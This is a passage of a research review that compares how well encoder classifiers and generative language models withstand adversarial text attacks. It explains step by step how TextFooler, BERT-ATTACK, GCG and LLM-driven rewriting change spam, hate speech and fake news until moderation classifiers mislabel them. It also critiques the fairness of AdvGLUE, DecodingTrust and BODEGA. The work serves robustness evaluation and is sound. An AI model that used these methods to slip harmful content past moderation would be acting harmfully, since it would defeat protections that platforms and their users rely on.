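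An encoder's setup can affect its score as much as a prompt affects a generative model's. In Baral and colleagues' experiments, correcting one tokenizer setting raised NepBERTa's score by 8.4 points, about the same as the expected gap between the best and worst of ten example orders on AG News. A benchmark that reports the spread over several prompts for a generative model should therefore also report the spread over several seeds for an encoder.

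## Can an attack test both kinds of model equally hard?

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. If TextFooler overturns 90% of an encoder's correct answers and 30% of a prompted model's, the prompted model may be more robust, or TextFooler may be a poor attack on it. In a fair test, the attacker has the same information about both models and can make the same changes to the text. Several well-known comparisons don't meet these conditions.

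### How TextFooler searches

Di Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019. It replaces words one at a time and uses the model's own probabilities to decide which words to replace and what to put in their place. Suppose a fine-tuned encoder gives the review "A three-hour cinema master class" a 97% probability of being positive. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the true label falls. Deleting "master" might lower it to 70%, "class" to 80%, "cinema" to 95% and "three-hour" to 96%. The attack therefore starts with "master", which has an importance of 27 points. It skips very common words such as "a".
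2. **Find similar words.** A table of word vectors, in which synonyms lie close together, supplies candidates such as "expert", "captain" and "masterful".
3. **Filter for grammar and meaning.** TextFooler drops candidates that are a different part of speech, here "masterful". It also drops those that make the new sentence too different from the original, according to a separate similarity model.
4. **Query the model.** If a remaining candidate flips the label, the attack stops and returns the altered text. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label most and moves on to the next word.

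In this example, "expert" lowers the probability to 62% and "captain" to 66%, so the attack keeps "expert". It then replaces "class" with "lesson", and the probability falls to 44%. The encoder now labels "A three-hour cinema expert lesson" as negative. If TextFooler had run out of words to replace before the label changed, the attack would have failed.

TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK also begin by finding the words that most affect the model's prediction. TextBugger then misspells those words, while BERT-ATTACK replaces them with words that BERT predicts will fit the context.

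### What a written label takes away

The attack needs a probability from every query to rank the words and choose between candidates. Suppose the attacker sees only a prompted model's written answer. The model still answers "positive" when any single word is deleted, so every word gets an importance of zero. It also answers "positive" when "expert" replaces "master", so the attack has no basis for keeping that change and never finds that "expert" and "lesson" together would change the answer.

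When a model returns probabilities, TextFooler needs to test at most 20 deletions and 200 replacements for a text with 20 replaceable words and ten candidates for each. Without probabilities, trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical, because there are 200 ways to change one word, 19,000 ways to change two and 1.14 million ways to change three. A low attack success rate for TextFooler on a model that returns no probabilities may therefore reflect the missing probabilities rather than robustness.

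An attack described as "black-box" may still need the model's class scores. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a black-box attack called GAversary, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly mixes and mutates the most promising ones. It judges each version by the gap between the model's two class scores. If the model gave only written labels, all the unsuccessful versions would tie.

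GAversary also shows why the permitted changes matter. In its best result, it cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack, BAE, cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed almost twice as many words and had no limits on part of speech or similarity in meaning, which may explain part of its advantage.

Researchers can give the attacker equal information about both models in two ways. They can use the generative model's scores for the label tokens, which is possible with downloaded weights, or they can hide the encoder's probabilities and attack both models using only their predicted labels. The second option works for any model, but it understates the risk to an encoder whose weights an attacker can download.

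### When probabilities hide the signal

Even a model that returns probabilities can give an attack too little to work with. The softmax function can include a temperature T, which divides the scores before it turns them into probabilities:

p(class) = exp(score of class / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all classes

Suppose the true label's score is 8 higher than the other label's, and deleting a word narrows the gap to 6. With a temperature of T = 1, the probability of the true label falls from 99.97% to 99.75%, a small but usable signal. With T = 4, it falls from 88% to 82%. With T = 0.1, both probabilities are so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to 100%. The predicted label is the same in all three cases.

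Raina and colleagues raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18% to 54% this way. They call the effect an illusion of robustness. To remove it, they chose the temperature that best fit the model's probabilities to a set of clean, labelled texts, attacked a copy of the model set to that temperature, and tested the resulting texts on the original overconfident model. Its accuracy under attack fell back to 17.8%, where it had started.

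Extreme underconfidence has a similar, weaker effect. With all probabilities close to 50%, accuracy under TextFooler was 21%, and under a character-level attack it rose from 20% to 32%. Fitting the temperature to clean texts did not fix this, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa normally, except that they rescaled every training update to a fixed size. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 47%, but fell to 19% after recalibration. For a model trained with a form of adversarial training that rescales updates in the same way, recalibration lowered accuracy from 57% to 18%.

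High-temperature training, the method behind Wang and Lin's best defences, can also have this problem. It divides the model's scores only during training, so the model learns to produce scores that are very far apart. With a divisor of 10, a gap of 40 gives a probability of 98% during training. Without the division, the probability differs from 100% only in the sixteenth decimal place, so TextFooler has almost no change in probability to guide its attack.

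Raina and colleagues recalibrated their high-temperature models before attacking them, and some of the benefit remained. Accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Wang and Lin, who do not report recalibrating, found that high-temperature training gave a gain of about 46 points on SST2. The datasets and training temperatures differ, so it is unknown how much of that gain is real robustness, but the eight-point gain after recalibration suggests that much of it is not.

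Raina and colleagues tested only encoders and list generative models as future work. A generative model's label-token probabilities also come from a softmax function, so overconfidence should interfere with TextFooler in the same way. Adjusting the temperature should also fix the problem. The difference between two label tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores before the softmax, so a researcher who has both log-probabilities can apply any temperature. This fails if the provider returns only the few most probable tokens and leaves out one of the labels.

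A written label is the extreme case, equivalent to a temperature close to zero. Whichever label the model picks gets a probability of 100%, and the attacker cannot undo this. A prompted model that returns only labels can therefore look robust to TextFooler for the same reason an overconfident encoder does.

### Texts made against BERT and RoBERTa

A fixed adversarial set avoids these problems because testing a new model on it requires no search, so it works even with a model that returns only written answers.

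The best-known set of this kind is AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built it in *Adversarial GLUE* by applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three tasks about whether one sentence follows from or answers another (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They ran the search algorithms against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three, and then asked human raters to check its label.

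About two thirds of the 4,978 test items went through this selection. The others did not need it, because people wrote them or because they only add a distraction, such as a random web link.

Keeping only the altered texts that fool the attacked model biases the comparison against that model. Suppose two models are equally robust, each misclassifying 40% of altered texts, and their errors are independent. If a researcher keeps only the texts that fool the first model, it scores 0% on the resulting set and the second scores 60%. Keeping only the texts that fool the second model would reverse the scores.

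The scores on AdvGLUE fit this pattern, though not perfectly. A newly trained BERT-large averaged 86% on GLUE but 34% on AdvGLUE, where it did worse than random guessing on every task. DeBERTa-large, which the algorithms had not attacked, scored 61%, compared with 50% for RoBERTa-large. But ELECTRA-large, another encoder they had not attacked, scored only 42%.

For a generative model, AdvGLUE mainly tests whether texts that fool BERT and RoBERTa also fool a different model, which is called transfer. A high score does not show how well the model would resist attacks aimed directly at it. Newer models may also have seen AdvGLUE's development set in training because it is public, although most of the test labels are secret.

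### ChatGPT on AdvGLUE in 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and nine other models, including DeBERTa-large, on the AdvGLUE development set. ChatGPT had the lowest attack success rate on all five tasks (39.9% on SST-2, for example).

The appendix defines attack success rate in the usual way, relative to the texts that a model originally classified correctly, but these figures match the plain error rate on all altered texts. For SST-2, 59 errors on 148 texts give 39.9%, and ChatGPT's other four scores also correspond to whole numbers of errors out of the full sets. The paper does not report accuracy on the original texts, so readers cannot tell how many of these errors the attacks caused.

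Two of the generative models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and BLOOM with 176 billion, have identical scores on all five tasks. Both may have given the same label to nearly every text, or the table may contain a mistake. Either way, these scores are weak evidence about robustness. The generative models' unrestricted output may also have lowered their scores, and Wang, Hu and colleagues processed some answers by hand.

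DeBERTa had a bigger disadvantage. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran every model zero-shot and did no fine-tuning themselves, but for the natural language inference tasks they used a version of DeBERTa that its developers had already trained on inference. The AdvGLUE paper reports results for a DeBERTa-large fine-tuned on each task, and the table compares the accuracies in percent.

| Task | ChatGPT, zero-shot | DeBERTa, zero-shot | DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the task |
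|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.1 | 33.1 | 57.9 |
| QQP | 82.1 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| MNLI | 67.8 | 35.5 | 58.4 |
| QNLI | 65.5 | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| RTE | 75.3 | 39.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | 70.2 | 44.4 | 62.7 |

ChatGPT's average lead falls from 26 points to between 7 and 8, and on RTE the fine-tuned encoder is ahead. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from the test set rather than the much smaller development set. The remaining lead may also partly reflect the choice of texts, since DeBERTa is more closely related to BERT and RoBERTa than ChatGPT is.

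### Texts made against generative models

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fixes two of these weaknesses. It reports clean accuracy next to accuracy on the altered texts. It also adds a second test set, AdvGLUE++, built by attacking three open generative models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Since these models have no classification head, the attacks used the probability of each candidate label given the prompt. The table shows average accuracies over the GLUE tasks, with the drop in percentage points.

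| Model | Altered texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard | AdvGLUE | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | 79.1 | 49.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | 87.6 | 55.6 | 32.0 |

On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 was less accurate than the leaderboard model on clean texts, but its accuracy fell far less on the adversarial ones. On the texts made against Alpaca, its accuracy fell more than the leaderboard model's had on AdvGLUE. GPT-4 was the same in both tests, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on which models the attackers had used to make the texts.

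AdvGLUE also contains sentence-level and handwritten items, which AdvGLUE++ does not, so the averages mix different kinds of attack. Looking at one attack method at a time removes this difference. These are the error rates in percent for texts made with TextFooler and TextBugger:

| Texts made against | TextFooler: GPT-4 | TextFooler: GPT-3.5 | TextBugger: GPT-4 | TextBugger: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
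| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 40.9 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 32.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 57.2 | 64.6 | 34.1 | 45.7 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 28.9 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 40.3 |

Both GPT models had higher error rates on every set of texts altered to fool a generative model than on the set altered to fool encoders. Wang, Chen and colleagues call these error rates "attack success rates", but they calculate them as one minus accuracy on the altered texts, so the rates include errors the models would have made without the alterations.

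The pattern does not hold for every task. On SST-2, the only sentiment task, GPT-4 scored 77% to 85% on the three parts of AdvGLUE++ and 70% on AdvGLUE. Sentence-level changes probably explain some of the gap, because they were the hardest part of AdvGLUE for GPT-4.

*DecodingTrust* reports no results for BERT or RoBERTa on AdvGLUE++, so half of the comparison is missing. If texts made against Alpaca fooled encoders less often than they fooled GPT-4, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses. Even AdvGLUE++ tests only whether attacks transfer to GPT-4, because the search for adversarial texts never queried GPT-4.

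### Attacks written by language models

In *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B directly, using only the labels the models returned. They chose four tasks in which an attacker would have a motive: detecting spam (with two datasets), hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They started only from harmful texts that the target model had classified correctly.

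Language models carry out the whole attack. In the stronger version, one model explains the target's label, a second plans how to change the text, a third rewrites it, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the target still gives the correct label or the similarity is too low, the process repeats for up to eight rounds. The explanation partly replaces the word ranking that TextFooler gets from probabilities. A simpler version leaves out the explanation and the plan.

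In the main experiment, the target model also played all the attacking roles. In a second experiment, GPT-4o attacked Llama. The table gives the stronger version's attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset | Llama attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.5 | 53.1 | 51.5 |
| Other spam | 61.3 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
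| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 53.0 | 75.0 |
| Fake news | 100.0 | 60.9 | 65.5 |
| Average | 81.9 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

When each model attacks itself, Llama looks less robust than GPT-4o, because attacks on it have an average success rate 15 points higher. When GPT-4o attacks both models, the average for Llama is almost six points lower than for GPT-4o. The results probably differ because Llama scored similarity too leniently. Sultana and colleagues found that it gave high scores to rewritten spam that kept only fragments of the original. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same attacker and judge for both.

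These attacks succeeded far more often than *PromptAttack*, an earlier method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. PromptAttack's success rate never exceeded 1.2% on either model, so testing with it alone would have made both look almost perfectly robust.

Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful texts on other classifiers. On a BERT model trained to detect toxic comments, 91% of the texts made with Llama and 68% of those made with GPT-4o succeeded. Across all five datasets, the transfer rates ranged from 68% to 100%. Texts made against generative models can therefore work against an encoder too, though Sultana and colleagues did not attack an encoder directly with this method. The attack needs only a label, so it is one of the few that would work in the same way on BERT and on a hosted chatbot.

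High transfer rates can also come from rewrites that change a text's correct label. If a rewritten comment is no longer toxic, every good classifier will label it as harmless, and the program will count each of those answers as a success. Sultana and colleagues found some evidence of this when they looked through the texts. Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, spam often had a placeholder instead of the suspicious link or phone number, and some fake news contained new fictional scenarios. All of these texts had passed a language model's check for similarity to the originals.

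### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

The best evidence from human raters comes from AdvGLUE. Five people labelled each altered text that reached them, and Wang, Xu and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

Raters rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the texts they saw, 30% to 40% because the raters disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all the texts, because they did not fool all three models or because too many words had changed. The abstract's statement that around 90% of the texts either changed the meaning or misled the raters therefore overstates what the raters found.

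This rate may not hold for all attacks. The raters saw only texts that had fooled three models, and a text is more likely to fool all three if its meaning has changed. Other checks found fewer problems. Zang and colleagues' evaluation, which the AdvGLUE paper cites, found that up to 34.5% of altered texts were invalid. In the sample that Przybyła and colleagues read, about 18% of the labels were doubtful.

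Agreement among raters also varied with the type of attack. Fleiss' kappa measures this agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Before the human filtering, it was 0.50 for TextBugger's misspellings on SST-2 but only 0.20 for TextFooler's replacement words. People can easily understand a misspelled word, but a poor synonym may leave them unsure what the sentence means.

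Even after filtering, a single rater agreed with the majority on SST-2 texts only 87% of the time, so 87% is a more realistic ceiling for accuracy than 100%. On QQP, a single rater agreed with the majority 89% of the time, and GPT-4 scored 92% on that part of AdvGLUE.

On the QQP texts made against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored only 23%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so either the attacks transferred extremely well or many of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels are plausible because replacing one word in a question can easily stop it from being a duplicate of another. *DecodingTrust* does not describe any check of AdvGLUE++ by human raters, so part of the gap between the two sets may come from invalid texts.

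Invalid texts also distort comparisons between models, because a model loses points for labelling a text correctly after its meaning has changed. Suppose an attack alters 100 texts and changes the true label of 30. A perfect classifier gives the new label for those 30 and the original label for the other 70, so it scores 70%. A worse classifier mislabels 10 of the 70 valid texts but keeps the original label on 20 of the 30 invalid ones, so it scores 60 + 20 = 80% and ranks above the perfect classifier.

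A direct attack stops as soon as the model's label changes, so if the model is sensitive to meaning, the search may end at a text that means something else. Raters who don't know which model was attacked could check a sample of the successful texts for each model to see whether the meaning has changed. If 40% of the successes against one model are invalid and 10% of those against another, the two models' raw attack success rates are not comparable.

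## Which kind is more robust when training and attack are matched?

An ideal comparison would take an encoder and a generative model of the same size, pretrain them on the same text, fine-tune them on the same labels and run the same attacks on both. No study in this section meets all of these conditions, but all of them train their models on the task, which avoids comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. In the studies that test both kinds, neither is consistently more robust, and the ranking changes with the task, the attack and the choice of encoder.

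### Models of the same size

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, come closest to matching model size. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI. The tasks were recognising hate speech, political bias and gender bias, each with 600 training texts and 1,000 test texts. They ran two word-level attacks, TextFooler and A2T. A2T uses gradients to find the important words, so unlike TextFooler it needs access to the model's weights. The table gives percentages averaged over the three tasks, and the last column also averages over the two attacks.

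| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, TextFooler | Attack success rate, A2T | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 73.7 | 57.8 | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 74.4 | 58.6 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 76.1 | 54.3 | 28.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 74.1 | 53.8 | 27.2 | 43.9 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
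| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 46.2 |

At both sizes, GPT-2 was somewhat more robust than BERT and about as robust as RoBERTa. A researcher who used BERT as the only encoder would have concluded that generative models resist attacks better, but the comparison with RoBERTa shows no such advantage. The two large encoders differ by 8 to 9 points in attack success rate, far more than GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-large do. RoBERTa-large is more accurate under attack than GPT-2 Medium almost entirely because its clean accuracy is higher.

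Turbal and colleagues also conclude that the two kinds are comparably robust, but their data are noisy. TextFooler succeeded on 74% of the gender-bias texts that RoBERTa-large had classified correctly, but on only 42% of the hate-speech texts. With so few training texts, clean accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 65% to 83%, so the results may not hold for well-trained classifiers.

The study mainly tested what happens when a model trains on 12,000 texts from one of these tasks before training on 600 texts from another. This extra step raised the average attack success rate of each of the six models by 2 to 8 points. For RoBERTa-base, the rise was 7.6 points, three times the gap between it and GPT-2. A model's training history can therefore affect its robustness more than whether it is an encoder or a generative model.

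GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained on different text. Weller and colleagues built pairs of models matched in size and pretraining text, so running the same attacks on these pairs would remove this difference as well.

### BERT against Gemma

Przybyła and colleagues compared BERT with two much larger generative models, the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. They fine-tuned all three on the four tasks in BODEGA, which are to recognise news articles from strongly partisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour. They then used eight attack programs to try to change the models' answers on about 400 texts per task.

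Most benchmarks cap how much an attack may change a text and then count its successes. BODEGA sets no cap and gives each altered text a score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the model's label changes and 0 if not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, usually between 0 and 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda sentence about the Trump administration takes six edits in a text of 131 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 = 0.95. If the label changed and BLEURT rated the two versions at 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

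A task's score is the average over all attacked texts, with failed attacks counting as zero. A high score means an attack often succeeds with small changes, so the model is less robust. The multiplication gives low scores to attacks that rewrite everything. For example, SCPN, a program that paraphrases the whole text, changed BERT's label for 95% of the partisan articles but scored 0.00 because hardly any of the original wording was left.

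Przybyła and colleagues ran each attack in two settings. In the targeted setting, the attack starts only from misinformation that the model has recognised, and the goal is to make it look credible. In the untargeted setting, the attack starts from any text, and any change of label counts as a success, even if it corrects an error. For each model, the table gives the clean F-score and the BODEGA score of the most successful attack.

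| Task | Model | Clean F-score | Best attack, targeted | Best attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BERT | 0.754 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Gemma 7B | 0.760 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | BERT | 0.641 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.627 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Gemma 7B | 0.684 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | BERT | 0.936 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.970 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
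| | Gemma 7B | 0.973 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | BERT | 0.755 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| | Gemma 7B | 0.723 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

On fact checking, Gemma 7B was more accurate than BERT but easier to attack. Targeted attacks scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT, the 27% difference reported in the paper's abstract. The difference comes from how often the attacks worked (on 80% of texts for Gemma 7B and 62% for BERT), since the altered texts were about equally close to the originals. On partisan news, Gemma 7B was harder to attack. The best attack on it scored little more than half as much as the best attack on BERT, even though it made three times as many queries.

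Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, and that smaller models may be a better choice for tasks such as content moderation. The targeted results support this on three of the four tasks, though the gap on propaganda is only 0.03 and is based on at most about 120 sentences. In the untargeted setting, Gemma 7B was harder to attack than BERT on two tasks, about equally hard on one and easier on one. Przybyła and colleagues also write that the Gemma models were more accurate than BERT on every task, but in their results the 2-billion version was less accurate on propaganda and the 7-billion version on rumours.

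### One attack decides the ranking

Taking the best of eight attacks is a sensible way to measure risk, because a real attacker would use whatever works. But a single attack can then determine which model looks more robust. BERT-ATTACK was the most successful attack on Gemma 7B in all four tasks. The next table compares it with TextFooler and with DeepWordBug, which alters single characters. The table gives targeted BODEGA scores, with BERT's first and Gemma 7B's second.

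| Attack | Partisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.44 |
| TextFooler | 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.39 / 0.21 |

A benchmark that used only BERT-ATTACK would rank BERT as more robust than Gemma 7B on three of the four tasks, but the reverse would be true with only TextFooler, the attack in Wang and Lin's benchmark and many others. Across all eight attacks and four tasks, Gemma 7B had the lower score in 16 cases and BERT in 14, with two ties. Even on fact checking, the source of the headline figure, five of the eight attacks were less effective against Gemma 7B than against BERT.

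The clearest pattern in these results is that Gemma 7B is more robust to misspellings than BERT. DeepWordBug changed BERT's answer for 64% of the propaganda sentences and Gemma 7B's for 29%. On fact checking, the rates were 27% and 3%. Gemma 7B was more robust than BERT on every task and in both settings. DeepWordBug misspells important words to make them unfamiliar to the model, and a model pretrained on far more text has probably been exposed to more misspellings. If so, Gemma 7B's advantage comes from the amount of pretraining text rather than from the architecture.

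Some of BERT-ATTACK's successes against Gemma may also be invalid because the attack changed the text's meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read a sample of its successes against their recurrent network. Of the 14 texts whose meaning had changed substantially, 13 came from fact checking (5) and rumours (8), the two tasks on which BERT-ATTACK made Gemma 7B look much weaker than BERT. A model that responds correctly to such a change is counted as fooled. Gemma 7B made fewer errors than BERT on unaltered claims, so it may well have responded correctly to more of these changes. Only human raters checking the texts made against BERT and Gemma could settle how much of the gap this explains.

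### Was the training the same?

Przybyła and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights but used QLoRA for Gemma to save memory. QLoRA stores the original weights with 4 bits each, freezes them, and trains small added matrices. In principle, this difference in training could explain part of the difference in robustness.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this on film reviews with three models of 770 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Training added matrices instead of all the weights changed the attack success rate by less than half a point in each case. Storing the weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits changed it by at most two points. These results come from one dataset and a different attack, but they make it unlikely that QLoRA caused a gap as large as that between 80% and 62%.

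The output format made a bigger difference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT, a family of generative models from Meta, both with and without a classification head. Without the head, the model had to produce "positive" or "negative" as text. The table shows results on film reviews, in percent.

| OPT model | Clean accuracy, text output | Clean accuracy, head | Attack success rate, text output | Attack success rate, head |
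|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 86.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| 350 million | 85.6 | 91.5 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.3 | 93.2 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 92.0 | 93.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 94.1 | 94.2 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| 13 billion | 94.3 | 94.3 | 15.0 | 16.4 |

Adding a classification head made the two smallest models more accurate but about eight points easier to attack. Their higher clean accuracy does not fully explain this, since their accuracy under attack also fell, from 66% to 62% for the smallest. In larger models, the difference was less than two points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to their attack, which can more easily find the most damaging direction when the last layer has only one score per class. If so, the models without a head may have been harder to attack with this method rather than more robust in general.

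That attack first calculates which words most affect the model's error. It then replaces an influential word with a similar one, choosing the candidate that moves the text's vector farthest in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Because the attack follows gradients, changing the output layer can affect how well it works even if the rest of the model stays the same.

Yang and colleagues tested no encoders. Their closest comparison is of the decoders OPT and Llama with T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. On binary tasks, the attack succeeded far more often against T5. On the film reviews in SST-2, it overturned 86% of correct answers by the 220-million-parameter T5 and 16% of those by the smallest OPT. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoders are more robust than encoder-decoder models.

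Their results for tasks with more classes suggest the opposite. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, the attack success rate was 11% for the largest T5, 20% for the largest OPT and 27% for the largest Llama. The attack also replaced a larger share of the words in T5's texts than in OPT's (about 16% against 6% for the two small models on SST-2), so it may not have tested the models equally hard. This comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a decoder is more robust than BERT.

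### Does size protect a model?

Gemma 7B has at least 20 times as many parameters as BERT, so BODEGA's results cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. (One table in the paper lists BERT with 340 million parameters, but the description names the base version, which has about 110 million.) Howe and colleagues tested generative models, most of which had classification heads, and found that size improves robustness on some tasks and not on others. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the larger model's size gave it an advantage.

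The experiments used ten Pythia models and several Qwen2.5 models. The Pythia models suit this purpose because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size. Each model was then trained on 20,000 labelled examples for each of six tasks. Four of these were classifying spam, classifying film reviews, and choosing which of two conversations showed the more helpful or the less harmful AI assistant. The other two were artificial tasks, which involved checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words. The table shows the lowest clean accuracy of the smallest and largest models, in percent.

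| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Film reviews | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| More helpful conversation | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Less harmful conversation | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| Matching passwords | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
| Longer word | 87.6 | 96.0 | – | – |

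The attacks added a string of tokens to the end of the text rather than replacing words. The strongest, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them over several rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, and keeps the best. The resulting string is gibberish, and one altered email ended with words such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick". BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one by one without gradients. The RandomToken baseline tries random strings until one works or it reaches its limit.

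On film reviews, GCG succeeded against almost 100% of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest model's. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, the larger models were more accurate but no more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and the harmlessness task, but not on spam and not clearly on the helpfulness task.

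Yang and colleagues found that model size had similarly uneven effects on robustness to word substitution. On SST-2, the attack success rate for OPT fell from 16% at 125 million parameters to 10% at 6.7 billion, then rose to 19% at 13 billion. So a 7-billion-parameter model's size doesn't guarantee that it would be more robust than BERT, and if it is, size may not be the reason.

### The strength of the attack

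Howe and colleagues found a much smoother pattern when they kept the model fixed and gave the attacker more computing power. They fitted a line to the attack success rate on a logit scale:

log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = a × log₁₀(k) + b

Here s is the attack success rate, k is the computation the attacker uses on one text, and a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. The slope a measures how quickly the odds of success rise with computation. If a = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as much computation to double the odds, for instance from 1:9 (a 10% success rate) to 2:9 (18%).

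A benchmark that reports one attack success rate per model measures a single point on the line relating that model's attack success rate to the attacker's effort. Lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so one model can be more robust than another against a weak attack but less robust against a strong one. When Howe and colleagues measured effort as a share of the computation used for pretraining, larger models often had slightly flatter slopes, though there were exceptions, such as BEAST attacks on spam, where slopes got steeper with size. These data don't show where an encoder's line would lie. To find out, a researcher would have to attack both kinds of model at several levels of effort.

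### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked some training texts, added 200 altered texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and from the unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

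Wang and Lin had much less success with adversarial training on encoders, whose accuracy under TextFooler rose to 11% at best. The contrast is weak evidence about the two kinds of model, because almost everything else differed too. Howe and colleagues trained on altered texts rather than shifted vectors, and they mostly tested against the type of attack used in training, a nonsense string added to the end of the text, rather than word substitutions.

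Training against GCG also protected the models against BEAST, but the protection depended on where GCG placed its string. When the string came nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The direction of attention may be one reason. In a decoder, an added string can change the vectors of the original tokens only if it comes before them. In an encoder, it can change them from either end. The position of the added text may therefore affect the two kinds of model differently.

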